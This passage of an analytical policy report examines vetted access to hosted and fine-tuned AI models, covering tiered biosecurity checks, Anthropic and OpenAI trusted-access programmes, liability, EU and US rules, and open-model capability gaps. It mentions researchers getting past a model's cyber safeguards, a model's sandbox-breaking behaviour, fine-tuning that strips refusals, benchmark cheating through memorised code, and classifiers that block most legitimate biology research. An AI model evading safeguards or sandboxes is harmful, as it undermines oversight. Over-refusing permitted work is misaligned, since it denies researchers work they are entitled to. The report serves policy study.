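| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
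| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, using a tool through an API requires the same checks as downloading a tool one level lower. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks on API users because the host can still oversee what those users do.

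The checks build on one another. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. The user can show that link with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation.

A user who needs a reason for access must also give stronger proof of identity, for example through a video call or government identification. The host checks publications, conference appearances or the employer's public mission to confirm that the user belongs to the scientific community. It also checks that the user has completed training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

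People who want their own copy of a level 4 tool face the strictest checks. The host reviews their project plans and may ask for grant documents, evidence that their institution supports or oversees the project, or the name of a colleague who can confirm the plans.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies ask for more, often including signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. A model supplies only a design, so its user would still have to obtain the physical material.

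#### Where fine-tuning fits

The framework has no separate rules for fine-tuning. Carter and Butchello note that some APIs let users tune a tool on their own data, and recommend guardrails and monitoring to keep this from adding new risks. But tuning can change a tool's level. For example, a general genome model is at level 2, so anyone may use it through an API. If a customer tunes it on laboratory measurements of a dangerous virus, the result looks much like the level 4 example.

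It would therefore make sense for a host to base its checks on the model the customer will end up with, which requires screening the training data before deciding what to ask the customer. If a file contains virus genomes, the host can then question the customer instead of rejecting the file.

#### Who uses it

Carter and Butchello do not name any organisation that has adopted the framework. Before it appeared, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, had committed to a shared platform that gives broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. Some companies also had similar arrangements by then. For example, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

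University laboratories may be harder to persuade. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that these committees took years to start rewarding open-source software. Most committees would not value a managed release as highly, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing for hosting. This would deal with the cost, but young scientists would still advance their careers more by publishing the weights.

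### Three customers with the same request

Suppose a host offers a level 2 general genome model for fine-tuning. A hospital laboratory, a start-up and an anonymous user each ask to tune it on genomes of a dangerous respiratory virus, paired with measurements of how well each variant infects human cells. Each tuned model would be at level 4. If the weights stay on the host's servers, the API rules require each customer to be identifiable and legitimate and to have a reason for access.

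The hospital laboratory could provide most of this in an afternoon. Its head would apply from a hospital email address, show identification on a video call, list publications and explain that the laboratory wants early warning of treatment-resistant variants. If the laboratory later asked to download the tuned weights, it would also have to document the project, perhaps with its grant, the hospital's approval and a colleague's confirmation, and agree not to share the model.

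The start-up has the same right to apply but less of a track record. It is eight months old, its founders have published little, and its website is one page long. Under the framework, the host can accept a company's public mission or a reasonable explanation in place of publications. A reviewer might ask the founders who funds them and where they will do the laboratory work. If the start-up tuned the model only on data from the gene-therapy virus in the level 3 example, its email address and a credible affiliation would be enough for hosted use.

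The anonymous account fails the first check. Its owner can still use the untuned model through the API, because level 2 tools are open to everyone there, but can't run this job without giving a name and an affiliation. The owner may be an honest researcher, but the host can't tell, and the possible harm is large enough to justify refusing.

The account's owner would also need the training data. The commentary from Virginia describes a proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues to sort biological datasets into five levels, with tighter access at each successive level. The proposal, published in *Science* in February 2026, would put the strictest controls on new data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. If laboratories adopted this, a person without credentials would have trouble getting the training data, as well as permission to fine-tune a model on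 it.

### How Anthropic separates users of one model

Companies that sell general models already vet some customers, mostly for work in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

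Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research, along with high-risk security tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Biology blocks fell by only about 40%, so biologists still have more reason than most customers to apply for Mythos.

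The distinction between Fable and Mythos would disappear if Anthropic published the weights, since anyone could then run the model without the classifiers.

Without joining either programme, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic restricts what these customers can do with the model more than who can use it. A host could similarly let customers use some tuned models only inside a product with a narrow purpose.

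Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, divides approved security work into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individuals can join the lowest tier, Defense Access. They need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, and both kinds of applicant describe their security work.

Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with permission, and it requires evidence of professional work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, publicly offers testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic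 reviews each application for this tier in depth with the US government.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI runs a similar programme for cybersecurity called Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they want to do, how risky that is and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

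Approved customers get fewer refusals when they make security requests, and stronger models require a higher level of approval. Blue approval reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra. Red approval also gives access to the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator has to turn them on for particular staff or projects.

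OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for legitimate biological work. An applicant must prove its identity and affiliation and describe research that fits its institution's mission. It must also name someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It may use the models only for approved research, which can include vaccine development and genomics. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for frontier life-sciences research, requires a separate application.

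| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, security work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Proof of professional testing | Authorised attacks, writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authority to test critical systems | Attack tests on critical infrastructure |
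| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Identity, intended use | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Identity, intended use | Fewer refusals on stronger models, some specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, insider-risk controls | Approved biological research on the main models |

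### Looser filters, but no fine-tuning

None of the published rules for these tiers mentions fine-tuning. They cover access to models the companies have already trained, usually with looser safeguards. Daybreak's list includes no model older than GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme covers only models released in 2026 or later, so neither includes the older models the two companies have opened to fine-tuning.

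The hospital laboratory could therefore get permission to ask a leading model detailed questions about a virus, but not to train the model on the laboratory's own measurements. It could put some of its results in the prompt, which may be enough to interpret a few variants, but learning a pattern from thousands of genomes would require training. The nearest substitute is a model that the developer has specialised itself, such as GPT-Rosalind. The developer then has only one model to test, but the hospital's data don't improve it.

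Microsoft's service has a similar gap, since Ayala's organisation could loosen the filters on its deployed models but not the screen on its training data.

To extend these programmes to fine-tuning, a host would have to approve each kind of job as well as the customer. A laboratory with permission to train on virus data has no obvious need to train a model on malware. The approval could name the base model, the type of data and the purpose, and the host could ask for a new application if any of them changed.

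The host would also have to decide who may use a tuned model, because many customers tune models to put them in products. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak customers to pass their access on to others. Anthropic makes some exceptions after a separate review. For example, a security firm's staff can use Claude for a client, as long as they check the work and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. Under the same conditions, a hospital could share a tuned model's findings with other hospitals without giving them access to the model.

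### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Vetting checks the person who applied, who may not be the person using the account. A thief who takes over an approved account can do everything the real customer can, including use any model the customer has fine-tuned.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to steal users' access. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small login device that, unlike a password, they can't be tricked into revealing. It also makes GPT-6 Cyber available only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their software's login keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

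Account lending is harder to prevent because the account's owner cooperates. Limits on the number of users help a little, as does Anthropic's requirement that organisations in its two higher tiers carry out background checks, though Anthropic relies partly on customers' own statements that they have done the checks. An approved scientist could also run a job for a friend, and the host would then have to rely on monitoring the account.

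### Delay

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval.

A two-week wait is tolerable for routine research. It could be harmful during an outbreak, when laboratories need to adapt their models to a new virus quickly, or when a company is under attack. A host can avoid some of the delay by approving hospitals and public-health agencies in advance and checking only the new data in an emergency. Anthropic already gives applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for one, while it considers the rest of their application.

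CEPI-style platforms could be faster still. Carter and Butchello suggest that a funder or research network could rely on what it already knows about its members, so a laboratory with a current grant wouldn't have to prove from scratch that it does real research.

### Independent and poorer-country researchers

People at large, established institutions can most easily provide evidence of their legitimacy. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that legitimacy checks are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A good scientist there may use a personal email address because the university's system is unreliable, and may have few publications that a reviewer elsewhere would recognise.

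They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automatic check to decide. Another participant stressed that all legitimate users should have free or cheap access. These changes would help but would make decisions slower and less consistent. A rule that accepts any reasonable explanation is also easier for a skilled liar to exploit.

Hosting can also widen access, because it spares users the cost of running a model themselves. An affiliated small clinic without its own hardware may be better off with vetted hosting than with open weights. Vetted hosting is worse for an independent expert who could run the model but has no affiliation.

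The existing programmes treat independent researchers unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept individuals for defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. The evidence Anthropic lists for smaller testing firms includes a year of business registration, which the eight-month-old start-up would not have.

Some people will also distrust whoever does the checking. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said scientists might withhold their identity for fear that their research interests would expose them to intimidation or funding cuts. International users might avoid a platform run by the US government. A foreign electricity company could have the same worry about Specialized Access, since the US government would help review its application, which would describe critical systems the company wants to test.

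### Commercial bias

A company that sells access has reasons to favour its best customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. That may be a sensible way to start with known organisations, but it makes access depend on an existing commercial relationship. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak are better on this point, because they state that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

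A host also has a financial reason to accept weak evidence from a large customer, because it earns nothing from customers it rejects. Publishing the criteria makes both kinds of favouritism easier to spot, and Carter and Butchello ask for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. Anthropic's cyber guide comes fairly close to this for Red Team Access by listing acceptable evidence. However, both companies keep the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion.

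Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). But these subscriptions don't remove Fable's biology safeguards, so a scientist whose work triggers them also needs approval for Mythos.

A sharper conflict arises when the host competes with its applicants. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments, plans to run its own drug programmes and has bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic now vets researchers in a field it is entering, though there is no evidence that it has treated a competitor unfairly.

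Fine-tuning would make this conflict worse, because the applicant would have to hand over its training data as well as its plans. A small drug company might reasonably refuse to show either to a possible rival. An independent body, much like the neutral organisation Shevlane proposed, could review the application and tell the host only which kinds of job to allow. The drug company would also want technical limits on which of the host's staff could see its data.

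## Who is legally responsible for a tuned model, and who oversees the host?

Few laws deal with hosts, and none requires a host to submit its decisions about customers to an independent body. Most rules that affect a tuned model apply to the developer that trained it or the customer that uses it, although the host is often in the best position to notice a problem.

### A chatbot gives dangerous advice

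Suppose the insurer puts its tuned model into a chatbot for policyholders. After a flood, a woman asks whether she can switch her electricity back on. The chatbot tells her she can, and she gets a severe electric shock. The host is a cloud company separate from the model's developer, as when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model.

The developer could have trained the base model to give cautious answers about electricity, and warned customers that tuning can weaken such caution. The host could have tested the tuned model and filtered its answers, though a filter built to catch violence and hate would probably have missed this answer. The insurer knew that flooded policyholders would use the chatbot. It could have tested the chatbot on questions like this one or passed such questions to staff, so on these facts it seems the most at fault.

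Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the untuned model gives the same answer, the tuning did not cause the problem, and more of the blame would fall on the developer. If the host's tests had shown that the model had become reckless, and the host deployed it without telling the insurer, the host would be harder to excuse. Establishing whether tuning caused the problem requires comparing the model before and after tuning, but only the host can run both versions, and it may retire them before a court hears the case.

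Contracts usually favour the host. Standard terms for hosted models tend to make the customer responsible for checking answers and cap what the host will pay, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, an insurer that had paid $50,000 in fees over the year and owed the woman $2 million could recover at most $50,000 from the host. The cap doesn't limit the woman's own claim, because she isn't a party to the contract between the two companies.

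Courts have begun to hear such claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Suppliers may also face claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US federal judge in 2025 let a mother proceed with claims against Google, which she alleged had made a component of another company's chatbot. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

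In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. They can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its maker. Tuning on the developer's servers is arguably within the developer's control. A developer that hosts tuning could therefore find it harder to shift liability than one that published the weights, which would be odd because the host took more care to keep control.

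### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies even if no one has been harmed. The provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

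Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ*, which still gave this threshold in spring 2026, describes such cases as exceptional.

The insurer's job is nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is

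C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

- original training: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations
- one third of that: about 1.3 × 10²⁵
- the insurer's job, with 5,000 letters of 600 tokens each and three passes (9 million tokens): 6 × 405 billion × 9 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹

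The insurer's job would have to be about 578,000 times bigger to reach the threshold. P is the same on both sides, so only the number of tokens matters, and the insurer would need 5.2 trillion. Even the 10 billion tokens that OpenAI added for Harvey would be 520 times too few on this model. Adapters need somewhat less computation than the formula gives, so they are even further below the threshold.

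Customers of closed models often can't make this calculation because the developer hasn't published the figures. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a customer can't estimate the original computation, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't. The insurer's job, on a model of the same size, would still be about 150,000 times too small to reach the higher threshold.

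A customer that did exceed the threshold would take on duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the data it added. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, anyone who modifies it that heavily must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Usually, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the customer takes on those for the product, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For example, the insurer would have to tell policyholders that they were talking to an AI system. It would have more duties if it used the model to price life or health insurance, which the Act treats as high-risk.

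The amount of computation used to tune a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. A customer could undo a model's refusals with a handful of harmful examples while using less than a millionth of the threshold amount. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicative test for a significant change in a model's capabilities or risk, so the law leaves some room for judgement. But a regulator that relied on the figure alone would miss the changes that matter most for misuse.

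Hosted tuning also makes it unclear who is modifying the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always continues the same model's lifecycle rather than creating a new model. When Google tunes Gemini for a customer, the training runs on Google's machines, but the customer picks the data and the purpose, so the customer is more naturally seen as the modifier. The answer is less obvious for a job like Harvey's, in which OpenAI's staff redesigned the training. A cloud company that only runs another developer's model has no category of its own in the Act, even though it may be the only party to see both the training data and the tuned model.

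### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. In June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something goes wrong, as quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models, but neither law sets rules for how a host should check the people who tune those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning toward the total. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

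The federal government came closest to such a rule in January 2024 with the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", a check that banks already do. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, verify their identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

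The rule was still a proposal in May 2026, with no sign of a final version since. It was based partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have covered hosted fine-tuning unevenly. Its definition of training includes any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning counts. But the rule applies to services on which customers can run software of their own choosing. That description fits rented processors well but doesn't obviously fit a service like OpenAI's, and Tinker is somewhere in between. The rule also exempts American customers, and verifying a customer's name doesn't show what they want the model for.

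Privacy groups objected too. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argued that cloud companies would have to give the government customer details that an existing law forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or similar order. It also pointed out that companies would need documents from their American customers just to establish that the rule didn't apply to those customers.

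A newer rule affects some of the same companies for a different reason. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres since 19 November 2026. The rule applies if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that they should keep records of whether anyone in those countries owns or controls those customers.

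This customer check is legally binding, but it is meant to keep computing power from rival states. The insurer's job would take the equivalent of about 15 hours on one H100, and undoing a model's refusals would take far less. A criminal in a country that isn't on the list would not trigger the rule, however much computing power they used.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because nothing was shipped to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed the bill.

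### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The same uncertainty had already affected millions of people. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

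The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. This account comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal to lose, and it can't be checked against the letter, which gave no details of the security concern.

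Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for everyone the next day.

The order's legality is doubtful. Commerce can restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, as if it were an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, since the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The government would probably reply that users can distill the model, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the export rules don't treat handing over a finished program in the United States as a release, even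 though people can, with difficulty, work back from the program to its source code. One company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

None of this involved fine-tuning, because Anthropic hadn't offered it for either model. If it had, every customer's tuned version would have stopped working when the base model did. Customers could also have had duties of their own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business that built a controlled model into its software might have to keep foreign staff and contractors from using it, even indirectly. An insurer with an office abroad would have to work out which of its systems sent letters to the model.

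Other governments noticed that access could be cut off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned President Trump, over lunch at the G7 summit, about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". No country can do this to an open-weight model once people have copies. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) calls it perhaps ironic that such models have escaped export controls precisely because nobody can contain them.

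Still, the episode also points to an advantage of hosting. If Fable had been as dangerous as the government feared, the power to withdraw it within hours would have been worth having. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected to a secret letter with no stated evidence.

That process still doesn't exist. An executive order of 2 June asked for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the Anthropic order no developer could regard such a request as optional.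 The think tank often criticizes the administration, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The government still hadn't published the framework in October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear even which models the framework covers.

### Power over what counts as legitimate

Hosts use a similar power over their customers every day, with less publicity. Reddie describes AI companies as de facto gatekeepers that must judge users' intentions while competing for business. In fine-tuning, a few companies decide which changes to a leading model are acceptable.

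Some of those decisions are easy to defend, such as refusing to train a model on malware for an anonymous customer. Others have little to do with safety. For example, leading developers' terms have commonly barred customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. Reasonable people disagree about other adaptations, such as a frank sex-education tutor, a model for a weapons manufacturer, or a classifier that has to learn from violent threats. Users of open weights make these choices themselves, but a host makes them for every customer, and a customer it rejects may never learn why.

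A customer that one host refuses can try another, but competition helps less than it might because only Google now lets new customers tune a recent model from one of the three leading developers. Having few hosts also makes it easier for a government to restrict tuning. One letter to one company was enough to withdraw Fable worldwide, and a government that disliked a certain kind of adaptation could pressure hosts in the same way.

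Several remedies would limit this power without publishing the weights. Most exist only in part.

| Remedy | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Usage policies; some lists of accepted evidence | Pass marks for data and model checks; the US testing framework |
| Appeals | A chance to explain or fix a problem at some hosts | An outside body that can overturn a refusal |
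| Outside audits | EU powers to examine general-purpose models | Audits of whom hosts turn away |
| Public or non-profit hosts | Shared research services for open-weight models | One that can tune a leading closed model |
| Protected research access | Schemes for reporting flaws; access at the developer's discretion | A right to tune models for safety research |

Published rules are the easiest to supply. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, uses the example of encryption to answer the usual objection to governments publishing their rules, which is that it helps people get around the checks. For decades the export rules stated which key lengths needed a licence, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A host could likewise publish the kinds of job that trigger a review and how long a review takes, and keep the test questions private.

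De Mooy also wants fixed deadlines, which would make appeals worthwhile, since a start-up that wins after nine months may already have closed. At present Microsoft judges customers' responses to its own findings, and an appeal would achieve nothing for a user whom OpenAI has permanently blocked. A customer could sue, but terms that let a host withdraw access at its sole discretion leave the customer few grounds for a claim.

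Audits have the most political support. Trahan proposed that the government accredit private organisations to work inside the leading laboratories, assess their safety practices and call in regulators when a company falls short. De Mooy notes that a pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, includes independent audits. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, appoint outside experts to help and demand access to a model. It has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026.

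These schemes mostly assess whether a developer is careful enough. An auditor who looked only for missed misuse would push a host towards refusing more people. To detect unfairness, the auditor would also need to examine refusals, for instance by submitting the same tuning job from a famous university and from a small clinic abroad and comparing the host's decisions.

A public or non-profit host would have no product to protect from its customers. The service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built shows that a research host can work, but it runs models anyone can download. For a new host to offer a leading closed model, the developer would have to trust it with the weights, which could then be stolen from one more place. A host that depends on public money may also find it harder to resist a government than a company with billions in revenue would. A non-profit with funders in several countries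 might do better, though nobody has yet persuaded a leading developer to supply such a host with its weights.

Researchers gained a little protection when Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, alongside Fable's return. Outsiders can use it to submit ways around the model's cyber safeguards. This helps people who test a finished model with prompts, but a researcher who wants to test whether tuning makes Fable dangerous still needs Anthropic's permission.

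## How much misuse does hosting prevent when strong models can be downloaded?

A host that turns someone away prevents misuse only if that person can't get an equally useful model elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. The marginal risk of a release is H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the expected harm with the release and H₀ is the expected harm without it, given the tools people already have. This difference depends heavily on the baseline, H₀.

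The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that people without expertise were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI models than with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The increase could be smaller when measured against a model people can already download. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 4% of novices succeed with only the internet, 18% with a downloadable model, and 20% with a leading hosted model. Publishing the hosted model's weights would then raise the success rate by 16 percentage points compared with the internet, but by two compared with the downloadable model.

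The smaller figure is fairer to the developer, because withholding the weights would still leave novices with the 18% model. But it can mislead. If eight developers in turn publish models that are each two points better than the last, each can truthfully say its release added little, even though together they have taken novices from 4% to 20%.

### How many months behind?

Open models keep improving, so researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as time. They calculate how long before an open model's release a closed model had reached the same score.

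Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured how far open models released between May 2024 and December 2026 lagged behind closed ones. He used one fixed version of a benchmark index because the popular indexes change too often to compare models from different years, as HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Moonshot trained with less hacking material, matched a Claude model that had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Most open models were two to six months behind when they were released.

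The lag then grows until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. By then, 93 days had passed since a closed model first scored 337.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. That equals 8 points on its index, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When Kimi K3 came out in July, the newsletter Interconnects estimated the gap at about three to five months, down from six to nine.

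For misuse, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous skills matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI tested it on 70 separate tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the same model with closed ones on general and cyber skills. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

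| Skill | Open model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Raschka, in HeadTopics |
| General | Average of the leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Cyber, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
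| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

### Why a general score can mislead

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than on general ability, while Epoch AI's two estimates suggest the opposite pattern. The findings cover different models and tests, so both could be right, but together they rule out a simple correction for estimating dangerous capabilities from a general score.

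Many general tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, at 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder, it scored 32.2% while leading US models averaged 76.2%, although Raschka's index had K3 only three months behind.

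Familiar questions also make a model look more capable than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions can't have leaked into the training data. Memorisation can also raise scores on security tests built on public code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular reviewed the model's successful searches for planted flaws and found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of them. Closed models rely on memorised code too, so it's hard to say whether this makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller or larger.

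Open models can also gain hacking skills suddenly. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only four months after Mythos Preview and two months after GLM-5.2. Anthropic competes with open models and has an interest in alarming people about them, but Irregular, which ran its own tests, also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had seen. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks and refused none.

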